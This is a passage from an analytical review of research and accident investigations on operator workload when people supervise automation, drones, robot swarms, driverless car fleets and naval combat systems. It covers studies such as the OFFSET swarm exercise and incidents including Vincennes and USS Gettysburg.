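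### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Another approach, which researchers call transparency, is to show operators what the automation is doing and why. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises a widely used model with three levels. The first level covers what the automation intends and proposes, the second covers its reasoning, and the third covers the likely outcome of following its advice, including how uncertain that outcome is.

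Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. Agent transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a proposal or supervised automated agents. The results varied with the task and how well the display integrated the extra information. The review covered only peer-reviewed articles and conference papers, so it may have missed unpublished experiments that were unsuccessful.

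Several recent experiments use a simpler task than track management. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, students complete 150 missions, choosing in each one which of two uninhabited vehicles should search an area. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that greater transparency helped people tell good advice from bad, sped up their correct decisions and lowered their workload. Telling them how confident the automation was did not make their use of it more accurate. The experiment did not measure situation awareness, so people may have judged the advice better without understanding the wider situation any better.

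A heavy workload may change how people use an explanation. In a 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Vanessa Bowden and Loft, transparency made people's decisions more accurate when choosing vehicles was their only task. When they also had other tasks, it made them faster, more trusting and more inclined to agree with the automation. An explanation can help only if the operator has time to check it. Otherwise, the added detail may simply make the advice look more reliable.

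*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of extra information from that of a recommendation. Recommendations made people faster and more accurate. Extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The researchers had expected it to be most useful to people without a recommendation, and those people did seem to examine it more closely. Raw information alone may leave operators too much work, whereas a recommendation gives them something specific to check.

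These experiments provide little evidence about supervising many contacts at once, because each mission presents one choice that the participant need not remember afterwards. A track manager with ten contacts would have ten explanations to read, and reading them would take time away from scanning.

### Searching the seabed without sleep

Most of these experiments test rested people, but naval crews often work tired. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 active-duty military personnel trained in undersea threat detection, the task of searching sonar images of the seabed for dangerous objects. The images are recordings, so nothing moves and operators can work at their own pace. The difficulty is staying attentive during a long search in which threats may be very rare.

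The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four search sessions, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each set of images contained ten targets, five of the most important type. Each participant did either the first or the second session unaided. In the other three, software circled possible targets and the participant accepted or rejected each one. The software missed some real targets and circled some harmless objects.

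The software did not help rested participants. They found 79.4% of the main targets with it and 78.7% without it.

Nor did fatigue reduce accuracy. On a scale where a score below 70 indicates impairment, average alertness fell from more than 80 in the first two sessions to 58 before the last. Yet participants still found 78.3% of the main targets, and took about 73 minutes instead of the 103 they had needed with the software when rested. Their false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 73%. (These rates look shockingly high, but they leave out all the rocks and other objects that participants correctly passed over without comment.)

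Accuracy scores showed no harm from the lost night of sleep, but participants became worse at judging their own answers. They rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5. Confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6, but confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 when rested to 2.5 in the last session. A standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.75 to 0.70, where 0.5 means confidence is no guide. This matters because commanders use the ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object.

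The steady accuracy does not show that the software helped, because nobody searched without it when tired. In an earlier study by the same group, trained personnel kept up their performance through a similar night without such software. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are the more likely explanation.

Practice also complicates the results on confidence, because everyone did the tired sessions last, after doing the task several times. Trust in the software fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, which might reflect tiredness or more experience of its mistakes. Despite their lower trust, participants went on accepting about a quarter of the false cues and rejecting about a fifth of the correct ones. The statistical evidence for the change in confidence was only moderate, so the experiment needs to be repeated with some people doing the task for the first time at night.

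### Where a team gets overloaded

On a real submarine, a team shares the work, and one member can be overloaded while another has little to do. Roberts and colleagues built a simulator with nine workstations and recorded what the members of ten teams said to each other while following a warship. Nine teams consisted mainly of students and graduate recruits, and the tenth was a serving Royal Navy team. Each team did two scenarios of about 45 minutes, an easier one with five contacts and a harder one with ten.

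The sonar controller and the operations officer handled most of the messages. The controller passes on what the sonar operators hear, and the officer relays it to the people who estimate positions. The table shows the average number of messages each person sent and received, combined.

| Role | Messages with 5 contacts | Messages with 10 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Operations officer | 325 | 402 |
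| Sonar controller | 258 | 361 |
| Officer of the watch, who directs the team | 183 | 223 |
| Periscope operator | 82 | 54 |

In the harder scenario, the operations officer sent or received a message about every seven seconds. The periscope operator had less to do than before, because a near collision forced the submarine to dive too deep to use the periscope. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this operator could help with sonar at such times. They also suggest seating people near those they depend on and overlaying sonar bearings on the periscope display.

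Roberts and colleagues call the two busy roles potential bottlenecks, and the evidence supports no stronger claim, because a person who handles many messages may be dealing with them all promptly. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, counts frequent communication as evidence of how a team thinks only if the messages carry relevant information that changes what somebody understands or does. To confirm a bottleneck, researchers would have to measure how long each new sonar detection waits before somebody estimates its position, and show that the delay arises at the operations officer or the sonar controller.

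The harder scenario also took place in a different area, with contacts that behaved differently, so the number of contacts may not be the only cause of the extra messages. Total messages rose by only 24% although the number of contacts doubled, so the teams exchanged fewer messages per contact. Message counts cannot show whether the teams became more efficient or neglected some contacts.

Letting people see information they would otherwise have to ask for can relieve a bottleneck. Michailovs and colleagues compared two control-room designs with 16 teams of six novices. In one design, information appeared only on the console that produced it, so the people estimating positions had to ask the sonar operators how fast a bearing was changing. In the other, each console showed whatever its operator needed. Teams with the shared displays maintained better awareness, built a more accurate picture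 and reported less effort.

A second experiment, with 16 teams of five, gave the teams more to do and used modified displays. It confirmed the benefit to awareness but not all the improvements in team performance or workload. Removing the need to talk may also have a drawback. Michailovs and colleagues point out that spoken reports probably keep the rest of the room informed, including about conflicting information.

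### Students and submarine crews

Roberts and colleagues argue that their results probably have relative rather than absolute validity, meaning that a real crew should also produce more messages with ten contacts than with five, but the numbers may be different. They gave their novices eight hours of training, and the Royal Navy team's results fell within the normal range for the other teams. This is somewhat reassuring, but a single team cannot show whether experienced crews differ from novices on average.

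Relative validity is most plausible for effects that depend on basic features of memory and attention. An interruption probably slows submariners down as it does students, because both have to rebuild a picture they have forgotten. Experience may make the effect much smaller, because an expert can recognise a familiar pattern of traffic instead of remembering each contact separately.

The student experiments are a poor guide to how many contacts a crew can handle. Seventeen minutes of training is too little to learn which contacts are safe to ignore, and students doing several people's jobs alone may reach their limit sooner than a crew would. In the pipeline experiments, professionals outperformed students only when alarms came quickly, and experience may likewise matter most on a submarine when there are many contacts.

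The findings on automation may be too optimistic. The students who returned to manual control so easily had only recently learned to do the job by hand, and the automation failed within the same session. A crew member might use a reliable system for months before it fails, long enough to get out of practice at manual control, as Bainbridge feared.

The experiments also don't reproduce the long watches that crews stand at sea. Even the study of seabed searches covered only one night without sleep, with breaks between sessions, whereas submariners may sleep badly for weeks. Roberts and colleagues recommend testing their proposals further in realistic training simulators or at sea. Researchers could ask experienced crews to use automation in such a simulator for several full watches, then make it fail without warning near the end of one.

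## Studies of one person supervising many unmanned vehicles

Unlike a submarine crew tracking ships, the operator of several drones can tell each one where to go. Giving orders takes time away from watching, so the number of vehicles one person can supervise depends heavily on how many orders the vehicles need. Published limits range from about four drones to a swarm of 100 robots.

### Missiles and drones in the simulator

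The 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain that supported the 70% guideline is also a main source for the higher limits. They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated cruise missiles. The missiles flew themselves, and the operator's main job was to redirect one whenever an urgent new target came up. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. This puts the limit somewhere between 12 and 16 for vehicles that need no attention most of the time, although some reviewers cite the experiment as showing a capacity of 16.

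Drones that carry out a whole attack need more help. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports how well people supervised four of them at once in the MIT experiment that measured waiting times. Operators scored points for destroying the right targets and checking the damage, and lost points for hitting wrong targets, flying into threats or returning late. In the quieter session, everyone coped, whichever of the four schedule displays they had. In the busier one, with nearly twice as many unexpected events, scores generally fell. The lowest scores came from the three people whose display predicted periods of overload and recommended ways to avoid them.

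### Why predicting overload made it worse

The display highlighted times when several drones would need the operator at the same time, and dimmed the rest of the schedule. It then recommended a change, such as moving the deadline for one target. The operator had to request the new deadline from headquarters, which almost always agreed if the request came 15 minutes ahead and never agreed at the last moment.

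These requests added work because the operator had to decide which deadline to move and when to ask, then watch for the reply. In the busier session, people with this display seem to have made the most requests, which helps explain why they lost track of the drones.

The display also made later problems look as certain as imminent ones. A clash predicted for the next five minutes was very likely to happen, but one predicted for 10 or 15 minutes ahead was much less likely, because the schedule would probably change first. People allowed for this in the quieter session, but under pressure they treated all the predictions as equally likely. Because the software considered only one drone's schedule at a time, moving a deadline to remove one clash could create another later.

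Because only three people used each display, the experiment is better evidence of how such an aid can fail than of how often it would. An aid that highlighted only probable clashes and checked each recommendation against the whole schedule might have helped. Cummings and Mitchell contrast their result with a 2002 study by Heath Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervising up to four drones did best when the automation proposed actions and waited for approval. The MIT display also proposed changes and waited for approval, so the degree of automation alone does not predict whether an aid will help.

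Some overloaded operators concentrated on one or two drones and ignored the rest for a while, and others tried to keep all four going. Cummings and Mitchell illustrate this with two people from the busier session. The one who concentrated on two drones at a time missed three targets. The one who tried to keep all four going left a drone circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. Two people are weak evidence that concentrating works better, but the scanning arithmetic also supports it, because someone who cannot check four drones often enough may still be able to check two.

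Operators also destroyed seven wrong targets in the busier session and one in the quieter session. Operators whose drones fired automatically unless they objected were the best at answering questions about what was currently happening. They also hit more wrong targets than operators with either of the timeline displays that left firing to them, though that difference was not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, and warn against letting a system act unless someone objects where a mistaken action would have very serious consequences.

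### Giving orders to a group

One way to supervise more vehicles is to give orders to groups of them. Planke, Lim and colleagues tested this in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (2020) with five aerospace students, who searched for wildfires in a simulator. The students began with three drones and received more after 10 and 20 minutes, as the search area grew. They found three drones manageable and more than six difficult. Their average workload rating rose from 2.9 in the first phase to 7.8 in the last, and their rating of their own awareness fell from 9.6 to 4.0.

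Six is not a reliable threshold, because everyone went through the phases in the same order. By the time the students had the most drones, they had also been working for 20 minutes and had more ground to cover. Their mouse clicks rose between the first and second phases and then levelled off, even though workload kept rising. They may already have been giving orders about as fast as they could.

Planke and colleagues blame much of the difficulty on interactions between drones. Three drones form 3 pairs, six form 15 and nine form 36, so the work of keeping drones from duplicating one another's searches can grow much faster than the fleet.

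To reduce this work, the students could assign drones to a team responsible for one part of the map. Software then divided up the search, planned the routes and chose a drone for each job. Students tended to control drones individually when they had three and to switch to teams later. They seemed to keep better track of the situation when they used teams, but they chose for themselves when to use them. Those who never switched said they did not trust the automation, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

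With teams, students still had to deal with individual drones to fix a fault or point a sensor at a fire. They sometimes overlooked a drone in trouble because they were busy or assumed the software would handle it.

*From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler laboratory task, in which one command controlled every moving robot. The researchers put 15 small robots in a 2.2 by 1.6 metre arena and set between 1 and 15 of them moving at random. Eighteen people had to keep the moving robots inside the arena using a single button, which made them all turn at once. At full speed, a robot could cross the shorter side of the arena in eight seconds.

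People rated the task as harder and more arousing as the number of moving robots rose, although they often noticed no difference between close numbers, such as 11 and 13. Having only one robot was not ideal either, because people felt less absorbed and time seemed to pass more slowly. The single button kept the commands simple, but people still had to watch every robot near the edge, and turning one away could send another towards the edge. The study did not measure how many robots escaped, so it shows how the work felt but not how many robots people could control.

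An operator who can command a group of robots as a whole does not have to react to each one. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an interface on which the operator draws where a group of ground robots should be, and the robots spread out to match the drawing. Drawing the pattern does not have to take longer for 100 robots than for 10, but the operator still has to check that the robots are moving into place.

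Fleets may also change size during a mission as vehicles fail or return. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to report its colour. People tended to rate their workload higher when the number of drones had dropped slightly since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same. After a small rise, they tended to rate it the same or lower. This pattern faded with changes of eight or more drones, but sudden increases made people less accurate. Hunt and colleagues describe the results for small changes as modest, and the clips involved no commands, so the study provides little evidence about the best way to add drones on a real mission.

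### One commander and about 100 robots

A much more demanding test took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, during the final exercise of OFFSET, a programme to develop swarms for fighting in cities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how one team's commanders used drones and small ground vehicles to search a mock town for an important target and secure it. Printed markers stood for hostile people, explosives and useful information, and some had transmitters that could disable a robot.

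The commander stood in a building with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander issued "tactics", such as an order to survey a building, rather than steering the robots. Designers of similar systems often call these orders "plays". Software chose suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. Drones flew home automatically when they finished or an enemy disabled them. Before each mission, the team also combined many tactics into a plan with stages, so the commander could start a whole stage with one signal.

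On the main days of the study, one commander had roughly 80 to 90 real vehicles, and the totals above 100 include simulated ones. On 16 November, the commander sent out 74 of 91 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander sent out 103 different vehicles. The simulated vehicles took the same orders, but they never blocked one another or failed to launch, so they were probably less work.

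Only two people served as commanders. Both had helped develop the system and had worked on it since 2017. A soldier with a few weeks of training might do much worse.

### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated each commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks converted these signals into estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening workload. The researchers combined them into a score from 0 to 100:

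workload = 100 × (measured parts + assumed values for missing parts) / 70.4,

where 70.4 is the highest total in the model they used. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

They recorded 12,181 usable scores over 12 shifts. Of these, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the number of normal scores.) At five seconds per score, this is about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours. Eight of the 12 shifts included some overload, and none included underload. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

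These figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a constant average for visual workload, which was probably the most important part of the job. A sudden increase in what the commander had to look at therefore could not directly raise the score. The noise meter also failed for long periods. The researchers had trained the neural networks on people supervising a single simulated aircraft, so a score of 60 may not mean the same thing for someone commanding a swarm.

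Stress could push the scores the other way, because it speeds up a commander's heartbeat even when the commander is standing still. The estimates of physical workload were sometimes implausibly high. The commanders' own workload ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the estimates. But the researchers asked for ratings only about every ten minutes, and missed one during a period of high estimated workload because of a distraction, so the ratings may leave out some of the moments of highest workload.

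The number of vehicles was a poor guide to overload, as this selection of shifts shows.

| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles available | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m. | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11th, 4:30 p.m. | B | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 14th, 8 a.m. | A | About 90 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10 a.m. | B | 91 real, later 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, noon | B | 30 to 125 simulated, later 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |

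Commander A had the highest share of overload with only 26 simulated vehicles and very little with a far larger fleet, while Commander B showed the opposite pattern. The table cannot show the effect of adding robots because the shifts differed in many other ways, including the mission, the weather and which sensors were working. It does show that a small fleet could keep a commander very busy.

### What triggered overload

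On 16 November, important visitors came to watch, and the team tried to get every vehicle moving at once. Dozens of robots blocked one another as they left. Commander B would normally have waited for them to sort themselves out, but with visitors watching, B began giving orders to clear the jam. The highest score of the exercise, 70, came a few minutes later, while B was trying to tell which drones were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their jobs or been disabled. Overload accounted for 16% of the scores while the visitors watched and 5% afterwards.

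The visitors were only one cause of B's overload. The longest spell that day, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, began after most of them had left, when B was again trying to find out how many vehicles were active, how many were disabled and which needed new batteries.

The longest spell of high workload in the exercise came the next day, when the radio network kept failing. The team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles, and B was trying to issue orders while the system malfunctioned. Half an hour later, B had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work and a mostly normal workload, so a few unresponsive vehicles can apparently take more attention than a hundred working ones.

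The commanders gave similar explanations afterwards. Both found it hard to select vehicles one by one, which they had to do whenever they could not rely on the software to choose. Commander A felt close to the limit when told to launch only simulated drones from an area that also contained real ones, because a mistake could have endangered the crew on the ground. A also described sending out vehicles whose reported positions were at least half a minute old. Both said talking to colleagues added to the work, especially when somebody kept switching between asking for information and giving new instructions.

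In all these cases, the commander had to think about individual robots again. Grouping had let one person command a large fleet, but when the groups stopped working, that person had far too many vehicles to handle individually.

### Who else did the work

One person commanded the swarm with support from many others. Team members set out the vehicles before each shift, changed batteries, watched for danger in the field, and ran the software that passed on orders. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so keeping 80 in the air continuously would require four to eight battery changes a minute, which would fully occupy several people. Another person had to walk through the launch area with a transmitter to "revive" disabled drones.

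The commander did not make all the decisions either. A colleague sometimes chose which tactics to issue, and people had already worked out much of the mission when they wrote the plan. The researcher monitoring the commander also relayed radio messages.

Another OFFSET team divided the work more formally. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles: a commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander planned the mission but did not directly command the robots. So a ratio of one commander to 100 robots does not mean that one soldier could run 100 robots.

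Adams and colleagues' team tried two commanders on the last day, with 140 real vehicles. Each took half of the team's area. Commander A's workload never reached the overload range. A felt that sharing had made the job easier, but Commander B felt that it had made the job harder, because the two had to discuss anything near the boundary. The researchers measured only A's workload, so they could not tell whether the pair had less to do in total.

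### Why the limits differ so much

A limit of four drones can be consistent with one person commanding a swarm of 100 robots, partly because the commander was not attending to each robot separately. On 16 November, the mission plan began with eight tactics, each of which sent out several vehicles. If each tactic counts as one item, the commander started with eight, which is within the range of 4 to 16 from the simulator studies. This comparison is rough because a tactic that sends ten drones to survey buildings may need more checking than one missile on a fixed course.

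Each OFFSET robot also needed less attention than an MIT drone. An operator who is busy 70% of the time can give each of four drones 10.5 minutes an hour, but can give each of 90 robots only 28 seconds. The MIT operators had to change the drones' routes and, with most displays, arm and fire weapons. The OFFSET robots could often complete a job without further orders. In terms of the fan-out formula, they had long neglect times and needed little interaction, at least while everything worked.

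The missions also differed in how much failure they could tolerate. Suppose each vehicle has a 10% chance of failing because the operator overlooks a problem. If four drones have one target each and all four targets matter, the chance of complete success is only 66%. If a search has 90 robots and needs any 70 of them, success is almost certain, but if it needed all 90, the chance would be less than one in ten thousand.

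This advantage depends on the failures being independent. A lost network connection can stop every robot at once, as it did on 17 November. The advantage also depends on how serious each failure is. A search can continue after a drone lands early, but a drone falling on a bystander is a serious accident even if the other 89 are working well.

The field exercise therefore does not show that the simulator studies underestimated people. Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title because the commanders completed their missions. They did not test different numbers of robots on the same mission or count the problems the commanders missed. Their result shows that one expert with a lot of support could direct a large, highly automated fleet. It does not show that 100 is the limit, or that the same person could supervise 100 drones that each needed separate decisions.

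### Driverless taxis and trucks

Companies now supervise far larger fleets on public roads. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked autonomous-vehicle companies about the people who help their vehicles remotely. Seven companies replied, including Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, but none disclosed how many vehicles each person may support. Markey's office (2026) published a report criticising this secrecy and the wide variation in safety practices.

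Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published enough to calculate the average number of cars per operator. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance operators on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one operator for every 43 cars. The number of cars on the road per operator will be lower, since some are charging or under repair. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour that an operator is on duty.

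Waymo's operators answer questions from the cars rather than monitoring them continuously, so the figure does not mean that each operator watches 43 cars. When a car needs guidance, such as how to get around an obstacle, it sends a question that the next available operator with the right training answers. The car can reject the advice. Waymo told the senator in its letter that an answer takes seconds on average and that the cars resolve most of their questions before anyone replies.

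Sharing requests among operators greatly reduces waiting. In the simplest queueing model, requests to a lone operator who is busy 70% of the time wait, on average, more than twice as long as they take to answer. If 70 operators share a queue and are just as busy, fewer than one request in 100 has to wait. Waymo's real queue is less flexible, because only some operators can handle collisions and other complicated cases. The calculation also assumes that cars request help independently. If a power cut caused hundreds of them to request help in the same minute, a queue could form even though the operators usually had time to spare.

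The one-to-43 average does not show how many cars an operator could safely handle, because Waymo does not disclose how often its cars request help. If each car needed 30 seconds of help an hour, 43 cars would keep an operator busy 36% of the time. If each needed two minutes, the work would take 86 minutes an hour. The number of cars an operator could handle can also change quickly as the software improves. In its reply, the robotaxi company Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote assistance in 2022 but about 6% now.

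The consequences of waiting for an operator depend on what the vehicle does in the meantime. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. A late response may hold up a delivery or block traffic, but it should not cause a crash. Tesla's operators have a more demanding job in rare cases. When other remedies have failed, they can take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles per hour, and they cannot help another car while doing so.

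Companies can also reduce operators' workload when it gets too high. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it tracks how busy its operators are and can bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre or take some taxis out of service. One of the overloaded operators at MIT reduced the workload by sending two of the four drones home, but by then the mission had already gone badly wrong.

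## What accident investigations show

After a serious accident, investigators can often use recordings, logs and interviews to work out minute by minute what an operator saw and believed. This evidence also comes from a real emergency. But accidents usually have several causes, so it is hard to tell how much overload contributed.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe thunderstorm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire, and staff shut down much of the plant. They kept running one cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours after the trouble began, there was an explosion.

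*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes how the control system showed a vessel's outlet valve as open when it was shut. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel, and once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. The flare system could not cope with so much liquid, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and were ignited by a source 110 metres away.

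The operators had good reason to think that liquid was leaving the vessel, because their screens showed an open valve. To discover that it was not, they would have had to compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it. HSE found that the displays gave no overview of the process, so the operators had to work out its state from separate readings while alarms kept interrupting them.

According to HSE's later guidance on alarm handling, the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The professionals in the Louisiana pipeline experiment took almost 26 seconds per alarm at their busiest. At that pace, the two operators would have needed about an hour for all of them.

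This leaves little doubt that the operators were overloaded at the end, but it is weaker evidence that overload caused the explosion. As the vessel overfilled, more instruments probably went outside their normal range, so the accident already under way set off some of the alarms. The count also covers only 11 minutes of a five-hour disturbance, and the best chance to prevent the explosion probably came earlier.

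HSE also criticises poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms might have helped the operators notice that the vessel was filling. Shutting down the unit would probably have prevented the explosion even if the operators never worked out what was wrong.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

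On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* describes the flight as a routine one from Bandar Abbas to Dubai along a recognised airway.

The cruiser was fighting Iranian patrol boats at the time. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the captain also had to deal with a gun that would not fire and an Iranian patrol plane that had turned towards the ship. The crew destroyed the airliner seven minutes after detecting its take-off. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning that it might be a threat. If the other problems took up three-quarters of his attention during that time, he had the equivalent of 55 seconds to consider the airliner.

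The crew was wrong about the aircraft in several ways. The table compares what they believed with the recorded data, using details from the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* and the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

| | What the crew believed | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending, possibly to attack | Climbing steadily |
| Speed | That of a fighter jet | Much slower, and gradually increasing |
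| Identification signal | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | A different code, of a type that airliners use |

People on the Vincennes reported that the aircraft was descending, but it had been climbing since take-off, so out-of-date information does not explain their error. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, thought that stress, "task fixation" and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part. In other words, the crew may have concentrated too narrowly on the battle and read the data to fit the attack they expected.

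*The Vincennes incident* examines a more mundane explanation. The combat system gave each aircraft a track number, and the numbers of the airliner and another aircraft may have been swapped. Someone who looked up the wrong number could then have correctly read out the altitude of a different plane. Both explanations could be true, since a less busy crew might have noticed that the readings were inconsistent.

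The crew of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to Iran Chamber Society. It was therefore possible to identify the aircraft in the time available. But the Sides was not fighting the patrol boats, and it had a different captain, crew and equipment, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

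Officials and outsiders also disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that even taken together, the errors did not change the picture decisively. The memorandum approving the investigation report (Fogarty, 1988, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*) ordered that an administrative censure be withdrawn. *Tragedy Without Blame*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, objected that officials were blaming Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle but had no evidence that Iran could have passed on a warning quickly enough.

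### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships with missiles and drones. Early on 22 December, the cruiser's crew shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet from the carrier and narrowly missed another. Both people in the first jet ejected and survived. The US Navy released its investigation report a year later. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* describes it as the most heavily redacted of four reports on accidents during the carrier's deployment.

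The cruiser's crew were responsible for the air defence of the whole strike group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that they had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The crew took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, and members of the watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

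In the Air Force Times account, the strikes began at about 5 p.m. GMT on 21 December. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called superiors to voice concern.

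Several problems coincided as the jets returned. A new team was taking over in the combat information center, the room where the crew follow contacts and control weapons. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce their radar coverage, and a radar plane overhead also had a fault. The Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which sends aircraft a coded query and recognises replies from friendly ones, was malfunctioning too. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new team did not know about the IFF malfunction.

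People on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. When the jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", they mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at two jets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. They targeted a third jet but did not fire. The second jet's crew said the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, while the Associated Press reports that the cruiser stopped the missile shortly before impact.

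Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and a legal officer with the strike group had noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a missile. The group's battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fighting, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

### What "low situational awareness" meant

The investigators concluded that the cruiser's captain "had low situational awareness" and that the team could not help the captain regain it. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". But they wrote that earlier decisions, some of them beyond the captain's control, had constrained the captain.

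The unreported IFF fault shows how a crew can reach a wrong conclusion by reasoning sensibly from what they have been told. Suppose an unknown contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and missiles never answer an IFF query. If the system misses the reply from one friendly jet in 100, a contact that gives no reply is a missile about 99% of the time. If a fault makes the system miss half the replies, that falls to 67%. Operators unaware of the fault will still treat a missing reply as near-proof of a missile. If they also think that every friendly jet has landed, they have even less reason to doubt that the contact is a missile.

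According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay by the retired cruiser captain Kevin Eyer, ships under attack were supposed to destroy anything they could not positively identify as friendly. This made a contact's silence more dangerous. Such a rule protects ships from missiles, but it relies on working identification equipment.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but failed to provide "forceful backup", the navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

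Eyer describes three people who had relevant information. An operator on the cruiser received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. Another recognised the jet's radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for others to take notice.

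If Eyer is right, the problem was partly that the information did not reach the person deciding whether to fire. Overload may also have contributed, because people who are changing watch, landing a helicopter and expecting more missiles are less likely to notice a quiet warning. The published findings do not show how much. They also give little reason to think fewer contacts would have helped, since a single jet with no identification could still have looked like a missile.

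Eyer and the navy disagree about where most of the blame belongs. In an essay written months before the report came out, he argued that the navy tends to blame a ship's captain so that nobody asks about wider problems. He claimed that the cruiser's software had arrived with faults that nobody had told the crew about, and that these blocked IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare messages. The investigators blamed the captain most, and the Associated Press reports that they criticised the sailors for poor training and relying too much on technology.

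Later evidence partly supports Eyer. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes one navy officer as saying the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, and another as saying the navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system. But the cruiser's IFF had failed several times during the deployment, so the captain and senior crew had reason to be careful with it. Eyer calls the shootdown "inevitable" once the faults had occurred together, which is hard to reconcile with his own account, in which people could have stopped it.

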